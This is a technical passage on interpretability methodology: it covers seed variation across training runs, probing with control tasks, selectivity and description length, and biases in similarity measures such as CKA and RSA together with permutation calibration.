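Runs with similar probe scores may still have learned different things. PolyPythias models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but their agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of five runs per model size. Early in training, the runs became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged as they began to use context. Runs of the larger models slowly converged again, but runs of the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. Runs disagreed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a probing study of such words has more reason to use several training runs.

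### Outlier runs and moving layers

Two of the 50 PolyPythias training runs, both among the ten with 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in training loss and drops in performance. Anyone who picked one model of that size at random would have a one in five chance of studying an outlier. The researchers found the two runs by looking for accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for each model size. This rule can miss outliers that come in pairs. If two of ten runs are equally bad and the other eight are identical, the bad runs are at most two standard deviations below the average. Statistics of the models' weights identified the same two runs and showed them diverging from the others long before their scores fell.

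A claim about a particular layer may not hold across runs, even healthy ones. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that connect an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly". Attention heads are parallel units that determine which earlier words a transformer layer draws on. In nine runs of the smallest Pythia model, attention to the word that settles the meaning rose most sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. A researcher with only one run could have reported either layer as the place where the model resolves ambiguity.

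In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) found the same pattern for heads that attend to the preceding word. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in every run, but their position in the model varied. Trott recommends that researchers specify which aspect of a finding they expect to hold in other models, such as its function, timing or position.

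Broader comparisons between layers can be more stable across training runs. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured how similar each layer of a model is to every other layer, and the resulting patterns correlated at about 0.99 across three seeds. This is compatible with the results of Mehrer and colleagues, who compared the same layer in different networks, because two networks can change by the same amount from layer to layer and still arrange the inputs differently.

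### When only one large model exists

Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so other researchers cannot repeat the training to see how much results vary. They can still show that a property is decodable from a given layer of a single model, repeat the probe, test it on new inputs and compare the result with untrained networks. For a monitor that will run only on that model, variation between training runs is irrelevant until the company replaces the model.

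The same evidence can't show that transformers in general learn the property, or that a certain training method produces it. Comparing two single models is especially risky. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points, so seeds alone would produce a gap of 4 points or more about one time in six. The 2020 speech study has this limitation because it used one trained network of each kind.

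Smaller models from a public collection can show how much a score tends to vary. The estimate has to come from the same property and method, because some results are much more stable than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs at the 3-billion-parameter scale in which an extra stage of training raised the average score on several tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit. Extrapolating to larger models is also uncertain. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models agree more, but the only outliers in PolyPythias were among the largest.

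Checkpoints from the large model's own training are a weaker substitute. They show when a property appeared and whether the score is still fluctuating, but they all come from one set of initial weights. Mehrer and colleagues found that each network stayed on its own path throughout training, so checkpoints from one run don't count as independent models.

Researchers with access to the weights can also repeat the last stage of training, which takes relatively little compute. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B on examples of calling software functions, using several seeds. They identified features in two layers with sparse autoencoders, one per layer, trained only on the original model and applied unchanged to every version. (Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds also find partly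 different features.) They then mapped which features in the earlier layer tend to be active together with which features in the later layer, and compared the 10,000 strongest links. On a scale from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps with no links in common, the fine-tuned models differed from the original by 0.057 to 0.062. They differed from one another by 0.034 to 0.038, which is more than half as much.

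For a second method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the distance from the original model was hardly greater than the distance between repetitions. Recalculating a map on a different type of graphics processor changed it by about as much as changing the seed did.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, as in the Monte Carlo test, the number of such repetitions limits how low the p-value can go. With k repetitions, it can't fall below 1/(k + 1), however many pairs there are to compare. Four repetitions provide six pairs but still can't give a p-value below 0.2. Nineteen would be enough to reach 0.05, but they would show only what fine-tuning does to this particular base model.

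## How much of a probe's score comes from the probe

A probe's score can be stable across training runs and still depend heavily on what the probe itself has learned. Because a probe is trained on labelled examples, it may learn to compute the property from whatever information the representation contains. Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* points out that a network can label a camera's photographs without the camera having learned to recognise objects. Researchers use control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise, and description length to measure how much data or how large a probe is needed to reach a given score.

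### Control tasks for parts of speech

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers. They used newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags, and built the control task as follows:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word, keeping the overall frequencies of the real tags. "Run" might get the tag for adjectives.
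2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a second probe of the same kind, on the same representations, to predict the random tags.
4. Score both probes on held-out sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

ELMo can't have learned the random tags, because the researchers assigned them after it was trained. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Even a probe that remembers every tag it has seen has to guess on words that are missing from its training data.

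| Probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the small gain on the real tags may come from the probe. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, which gives the linear probe about 46,000 weights and the larger one more than a million. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units, which leaves about 10,700 weights, barely lowered accuracy on the real tags but made memorising much harder. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help. At a typical setting, it lowered the larger probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

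Selectivity does not separate the representation's contribution to a score from the probe's. The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy at memorising random tags does not mean that 71.2 of its 97.2 points on the real task came from memorising.

Low selectivity is not always a reason to reject a probe either. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo may hold some grammatical information in a form the simpler probe can't extract.

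### The more accurate layer was the less selective one

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two recurrent layers with an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Representation | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | 1,000-unit probe, accuracy | 1,000-unit probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
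| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 1 was 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2 but 5.4 points less selective. One explanation is that layer 1 is closer to the input, so a probe can identify the word more easily from it and use the word to predict the tag. Layer 1 could then score higher without representing parts of speech any better. According to the Stanford NLP Group page, the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better.

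Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, found a way to answer it. They gave one probe the word's embedding B together with the layer's activations h, and another probe the embedding with zeros in place of the activations:

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance. Both probes are given the word's identity, so a layer isn't penalised for making the word harder to identify. The usual comparison subtracts the embedding's score from each layer's score. By that measure, layer 1 held 0.20 bits of extra information about coarse part-of-speech tags and layer 2 held 0.16. With the new method, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1's lead fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so access to word identity explained about half of it.

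The layer with the higher selectivity was therefore not the one that adds more information about parts of speech. The untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6 with a linear probe, so high selectivity alone isn't evidence of learning either, although Barez and colleagues write that it shows that the representation genuinely encodes the property. A claim about learning needs the selectivity of untrained networks for comparison.

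### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with a count of bits. Suppose Alice has representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. Without a probe, sending one of K possible labels takes log₂ K bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.

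Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the cost of the probe has to count too. Otherwise a probe that had memorised every label would seem to send them for free. The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its seed and a training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe, and both train identical probes on it. She uses that probe to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

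L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The sum runs over every block after the first.

The table uses a small example of 80 labels with four possible tags, sent in blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40. It assumes the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels in block | Real tags: p | Real tags: bits | Control tags: p | Control tags: bits |
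|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no probe | 20.0 | no probe | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.25 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 0.40 | 26.4 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 6.1 | 0.70 | 20.6 |
| **Total** | | **42.5** | | **87.0** |

Sending all 80 labels without a probe would take 160 bits. After training on all 80, both probes might reach the same accuracy, but sending the control tags takes twice as many bits because the probe needs more examples to learn them.

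The variational code counts the probe's weights directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution that training produces. The first term is the code length needed to describe β to someone who knows α. The second is the average code length of the labels yᵢ given the representations xᵢ, when θ is drawn from β. A weight that hardly affects the predictions can stay imprecise, so it adds little to the code length.

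Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for real tags and then for control tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

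For layer 1, the accuracies on real and control tags differ by 5.6 points, but the control tags take 5.5 times as many bits to encode. That averages about 0.09 bits per real tag and 0.5 per control tag over the 950,028 training labels. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. It kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags.

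The benefit of measuring description length is clearest at the embedding layer. An embedding identifies the word but not its context, so the probe predicted random tags, which depend only on the word, more accurately than real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also ranks layer 1 above layer 2, as conditional probing does.

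### Description length for untrained networks

In a second comparison, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. The probing tasks were different, so the code lengths cannot be compared with those above. Each cell gives the result for layer 1 of the trained network, followed by the result for layer 1 of the random one.

| Task | Accuracy | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
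|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% / 77.6% | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Type of grammatical link | 94.0% / 90.3% | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0% / 93.5% | 27 / 34 | 27 / 35 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% / 90.7% | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 |

The random network needed more bits in every row. Voita and Titov present this as a large difference that accuracy hides, but much of the contrast between code length and accuracy disappears if one compares error rates. On parts of speech, the random network made nearly twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%), while its variational code was 31% longer and its online code 53% longer.

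The two codes can also rank the trained and random networks differently. For the last task in the table, layer 2 of the trained network had a slightly longer variational code than the random network (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits) but a shorter online code (55 against 65).

Neither a short code nor high accuracy proves that a network learned the property being probed. For parts of speech, the variational code was 483 kilobits long with the embeddings alone, 273 with random recurrent layers, and 209 after training, so random weights account for about three quarters of the saving.

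### The argument for the strongest possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should not restrain their probes at all. The argument has four premises:

1. To ask how much a representation R reveals about a property T is to ask for their mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known.
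2. The average number of bits per label that a probe needs can't be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting it from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the closest limit.
3. The network computes R from the sentence S alone, and processing can't add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
4. If no two sentences produce the same representation, one could in principle recover S from R. Nothing is lost either, and I(T; R) = I(T; S).

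The second premise implies that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. On this view, a probe that has "just learned the task" has done what it should. The last two premises imply that BERT's representations carry the same information about syntax as the original sentence. The same is true of a random network if it also gives every sentence a different representation, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that random transformer language models do. Whether syntax is encoded then has the same answer for every such network and layer, and researchers don't need a probe to find it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the representation.

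The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about the first premise. Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment shows why. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT can't contain less information than the word alone. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in Basque it was 0.36 with BERT and 0.29 with fastText, and BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, and they attribute the theoretically impossible results to limited training data. Even strong probes were therefore measuring how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is the better question, and call for a rigorous definition of it.

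### What the choice of probe commits a researcher to

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a definition a few months earlier. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

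I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any predictor in V can reach when predicting T from R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without R. The difference, H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), is the information about T that predictors in V can use from R. If V contains every possible function, this difference equals the mutual information between R and T. If V is limited, computation on R can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

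The earlier XOR example shows how usable information differs from mutual information. When the four combinations of two bits are equally common, the best linear probe on the bits gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the bits hold no usable information about XOR for linear probes. Adding the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) raises the usable information to 1 bit, although the mutual information is 1 bit with or without it.

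Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of a probe family as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. A linear probe tests whether the property can be read from a weighted sum of activations. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning tested a more specific hypothesis, that the distance between two words in a grammatical tree matches the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation.

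A failed probe therefore rules out only the form that the researcher tested. The researcher needs a reason from outside the experiment for choosing that form, because trying several families of probes and reporting the best one does not test any particular hypothesis. A linear probe is a natural choice for studying what the next layer can easily use, since that layer begins by taking weighted sums.

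To measure description length, Alice and Bob still have to agree on a probe family, and on a training procedure or a distribution over weights. Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family, however many examples it takes to find, whereas the online code gets longer when more examples are needed.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues point out that a probe can trivially solve a control task by memorising the tag of each word in the training data and guessing the most common tag for new words. Choosing a probe for its selectivity therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes knowing facts about individual words.

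Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned whether control accuracy measures the probe. Instead of a probe, they trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, so that GPT-2 would output the label as its next token. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random: real | Random: control |
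|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Prompting was the least selective method on the trained network, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the random network it barely beat the 12.6% accuracy from always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least. Control accuracy also fell sharply for all three methods when the network's weights were random, though it should have stayed about the same if it measured only the probe's ability to memorise.

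This is a good objection to treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone. The random tags are not in the representation, but the word's identity is, and it is easier to read from some representations than from others. Training does not always make it easier. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7% on the untrained network and 71.2% on ELMo's first layer. Their results may differ from Li and colleagues' because their untrained network kept the trained word embeddings, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights.

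The test on a random network may not show how little a prefix can learn. A prefix works through the network's layers, so randomising them may disable the method, as Li and colleagues themselves suggest.

### How recent studies adapt the controls

Part-of-speech probes can memorise words, and other probes can use different shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded the hidden states of two language models as they reasoned step by step. They copied each state into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the correct answer. Copies of earlier states led to the correct answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position.

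They therefore built two controls based on position. The first gave all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The second shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved the position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual states. The scores below give the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is chance.

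| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Success rates by position explain little of the real scores. All 50 probes, one for each combination of model and task, beat the shuffled control, though the weakest by only 0.042.

Hewitt and Liang's control can detect memorisation because the same words occur in training and testing. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) instead gives each multiple-choice question its own random answer and tests the probe on other questions. No probe, however large, can be expected to get more than 25% of those answers right. The control therefore measures chance rather than the capacity to memorise, so the paper's selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The result may still be sound, because testing on new questions already prevents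 memorised answers from helping.

As a control, *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another. On a task with two possible labels, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, which is what position alone would give. So position did not explain the real probes' near-perfect scores, but the control does not show how much those probes could memorise.

The same distinction matters for description length. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, says a selective probe should not compress control labels at all. But a probe compressed ELMo's control tags from about 5,100 kilobits to 470, because the words repeat. Failure to compress is a reasonable requirement only when the control labels follow no pattern that carries over to new data.

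In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) removed the repetition for some tasks. They trained linear probes on Pythia models to predict how likely a token is given the one or two tokens before it. No test sequence appeared in the training set, although its individual tokens did, so memorising sequences could not help. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the probe on the best layer explained 82% of the variance for pairs of tokens.

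Much of that score may come from how common the second token is by itself. When Wang and colleagues probed only for what the previous token adds to this, the score fell to 63%, and it was 18% for what a third token adds to the other two. A test set without overlap prevents memorisation, but a probe can still predict an easier, related quantity instead of the intended one.

A control can also show that a test is too easy. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted a probe as correct if the right answer was among its top ten answers. On a task about the colours of objects, a probe on one Llama model scored 82.4% with the real labels and 88.2% with the control labels. The task had only about eight possible colours, so a probe that ranked them all in its top ten would always be counted as correct. The paper rejected the colour results for all six models it tested. On a task about categories,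 such as "animal" for "dog", two models had real scores of at least 93% and control scores of at most 20%.

Some probes are so simple that they have little capacity to restrict. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) takes the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of examples and applies that direction to new data without further training. One control randomises the labels, and the other randomises the direction. The paper compares each result with both the average and the spread of the control scores, because the two controls differed mainly in spread.

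*Excess Separability*, the study of previously seen test questions, requires a probe to beat a surface classifier. This classifier uses averaged token embeddings without further processing, short strings of characters, text length and similar features, along with the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's was unreliable, because a researcher could produce a positive result by giving the surface classifier more features. In simulations with no memorisation, the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% as the number of surface features grew from 96 to 1,200, because it had more weights to estimate from the same data. The probe's apparent advantage therefore grew, and the rate of false alarms rose from 3% to 99%.

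The paper instead compares how accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels the surface classifier's score. It then subtracts the pattern found between two groups of questions that the model is assumed not to have seen. On real models, this correction varied more across random splits than the test's null distribution did. Including that variation raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

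## What similarity scores measure and what distorts them

Many studies check a probe's result with representational similarity analysis (RSA). Basic RSA trains nothing, so it avoids the problem of a probe learning the task itself. RSA and related methods have other flaws, though. Some scores rise with network size, some barely change when a representation loses most of its useful information, and most depend heavily on whichever properties cause the largest differences in activation.

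### Centred kernel alignment and neighbour overlap

The most common alternative to RSA for comparing two networks is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adapted for this purpose. Its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Y holds the second network's activations for the same inputs. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of inputs with a large dot product in one network also have a large one in the other.

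Suppose four inputs have the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one layer, and a second layer differs only in that its first unit's values are three times as large. XᵀX then has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 36 and 4, and XᵀY has 12 and 4, so

CKA = (12² + 4²) / (√(4² + 4²) × √(36² + 4²)) = 160 / 204.9 = 0.78

A linear probe can undo the change by dividing one weight by three, so it can read exactly the same information from both layers.

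Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to change when a representation is stretched more in some directions than in others. Canonical correlation analysis ignores such stretching, along with every other invertible linear change. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score that ignores all these changes gives the same result for all representations with as many independent directions as there are inputs. They also found that representations from networks trained with different seeds have the most variance along similar directions, which suggests that the relative size of directions is meaningful.

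Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input, the researcher lists the k other inputs with the most similar activations in each network, then calculates the fraction of each list that also appears in the other. If 3 of an image's 10 nearest neighbours are also among its caption's 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap for that pair is 0.3. The score is the average over all inputs.

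| Change to one representation | Unregularised linear probe | Linear CKA | RSA on ranked distances | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all vectors | same | same | same | same |
| Multiply all activations by one number | same | same | same | same |
| Stretch some directions more than others | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Change all distances but keep their order | can change | can change | same | same |
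| Rearrange distant inputs but keep every neighbour list | can change | can change | can change | same |

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a distortion of the kind in the fourth row can bring CKA close to zero without changing any neighbour list.

### Why unrelated information lowers RSA

Unlike a probe, RSA can't filter out irrelevant activations, and even a few such units can lower the score considerably. This may have contributed to the weak local RSA scores in the 2020 speech study.

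Suppose a layer carries two independent yes-or-no properties, with a units copying the first and b units copying the second. The squared distance between two inputs is then proportional to a·d₁ + b·d₂, where d₁ is 1 if the inputs differ in the first property and 0 if they don't, and d₂ does the same for the second. If each property is present in half of a large set of inputs, the RSA score for the first property is

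r = a / √(a² + b²)

With one unit for each property, r is 0.71. It drops to 0.11 when the second property has nine units, although a linear probe still decodes the first property perfectly.

The same thing happens when RSA compares two networks. Suppose one network has nine units for the first property and one for the second, and the other network has the reverse. Both contain the same information, but their RSA score is 18/82, or 0.22, and linear CKA gives the same score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls this effect sensitivity to multiplicity, and points out that two representations with the same axes can have arbitrarily different tables of distances. A low RSA score is therefore poor evidence that a property is missing.

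### Why larger networks score higher

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two features of a network that raise similarity scores even when representations are unrelated. The first is width, the number of units in a layer. If the activations are independent random numbers, the expected CKA between two layers of d units each, compared on n inputs, is about d/(n + d).

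| Units per layer, with 1,024 inputs | CKA by chance | Neighbour overlap by chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |

CKA is inflated for wide layers because it includes each input's dot product with itself. In a wide random layer, these are all large and nearly equal, while the dot products between different inputs are comparatively small. Two wide layers share this pattern whatever they represent. The inflation also affects layers that really are similar. With as many units as inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 would be measured as about 0.63.

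RSA leaves out the self-comparisons, and Gröger and colleagues found that its chance level stays near zero at any width. Some versions of CKA also leave them out, which removes most of the bias. But *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased, and proposes a related distance that has an unbiased estimator.

The chance level for neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. If the representations are unrelated, each input's two neighbour lists are independent random draws of k from the other n − 1 inputs. Each member of the first list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being in the second, so the expected fraction of shared neighbours is also k/(n − 1). For 1,024 inputs and k = 10, that is 10/1,023, or 0.0098, about one shared neighbour for every ten inputs.

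The second feature is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while a 24-layer and a 32-layer network give 768. The highest of 144 independent draws from a bell curve averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 768 averages about 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so their scores aren't independent and the real difference is smaller, but deeper networks still get more chances at a high score. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with random activations, for which the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

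### Permutation calibration

Their correction works for any similarity score:

1. Calculate the score for the real data. If the study reports the highest score over all layer pairs, use that maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the activations for one image, say, are paired with those for an unrelated caption. Use the same shuffle for all layers, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the maximum.
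3. Do this at least 200 times.
4. Sort the real and shuffled scores together and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
5. Rescale the real score s, setting any negative result to zero:

s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1. Suppose two wide networks have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while two narrow networks have a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.38 respectively, so the narrow pair now has the higher score.

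Step 2 has to include the search for the highest-scoring layer pair. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the score still rose with depth. A researcher also has to restrict the shuffling when inputs belong together, such as frames from the same recording, just as with shuffled labels.

### Do representations converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each similarity measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability. Some of these correlations, before and after calibration,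 were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears, while convergence in local neighbourhoods remains. Most pairs of models showed no significant agreement under a version of CKA that responds only to very close inputs. The models therefore seem to place similar sets of inputs near each other, but at different distances. "Largely disappears" is a little strong for linear CKA, since a correlation of 0.45 is still a moderate trend.

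Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. The threshold for a maximum tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which need not be the layer where the two models are most alike. If that chance level grows faster than the real maximum as models get larger, the calibrated score falls. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared layers fixed in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Their argument does not obviously explain the result for unbiased CKA. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly have changed that result.

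*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenges the local result too. The study kept k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, at 10 while increasing the number of items searched. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, and in a collection that small, even the nearest item may share only a broad category with the original. When k grew with the collection so that it always covered the closest 1%, the overlap stayed stable.

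Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of the fall comes from testing agreement at a finer scale. That is true, but the overlap between two models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew, so a finer scale doesn't lower the score for every pair. Most plausibly, image and text models agree on broad categories and much less on the details within them.

Captions also affect the scores. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent language models, but Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it continues if the captions are clean and informative. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) gives a possible reason why captions matter. Language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and models that are more sensitive to wording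 get a lower CKA with an image model. Correcting for this changed the ranking of the models.

### Passing the permutation test does not show learning

All 204 model pairs passed the permutation test on both global and local measures. Passing means rejecting the hypothesis that the two sets of activations are unrelated. It doesn't show that the similarity comes from learning, because two untrained networks can also pass. Wide random layers largely preserve the similarities between inputs, so both networks tend to produce similar activations for images that look alike. Shuffling destroys this agreement, so the real score is higher than the shuffled ones.

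Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, show how much similarity between the raw images can raise CKA. They made two random image networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one, and compared the networks' first layers on 20 photographs. CKA was 0.99 for this random pair, but 0.95 for the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on similar images. They then used linear regression to predict each network's table of similarities from the similarities between the raw images, and subtracted the prediction. CKA fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

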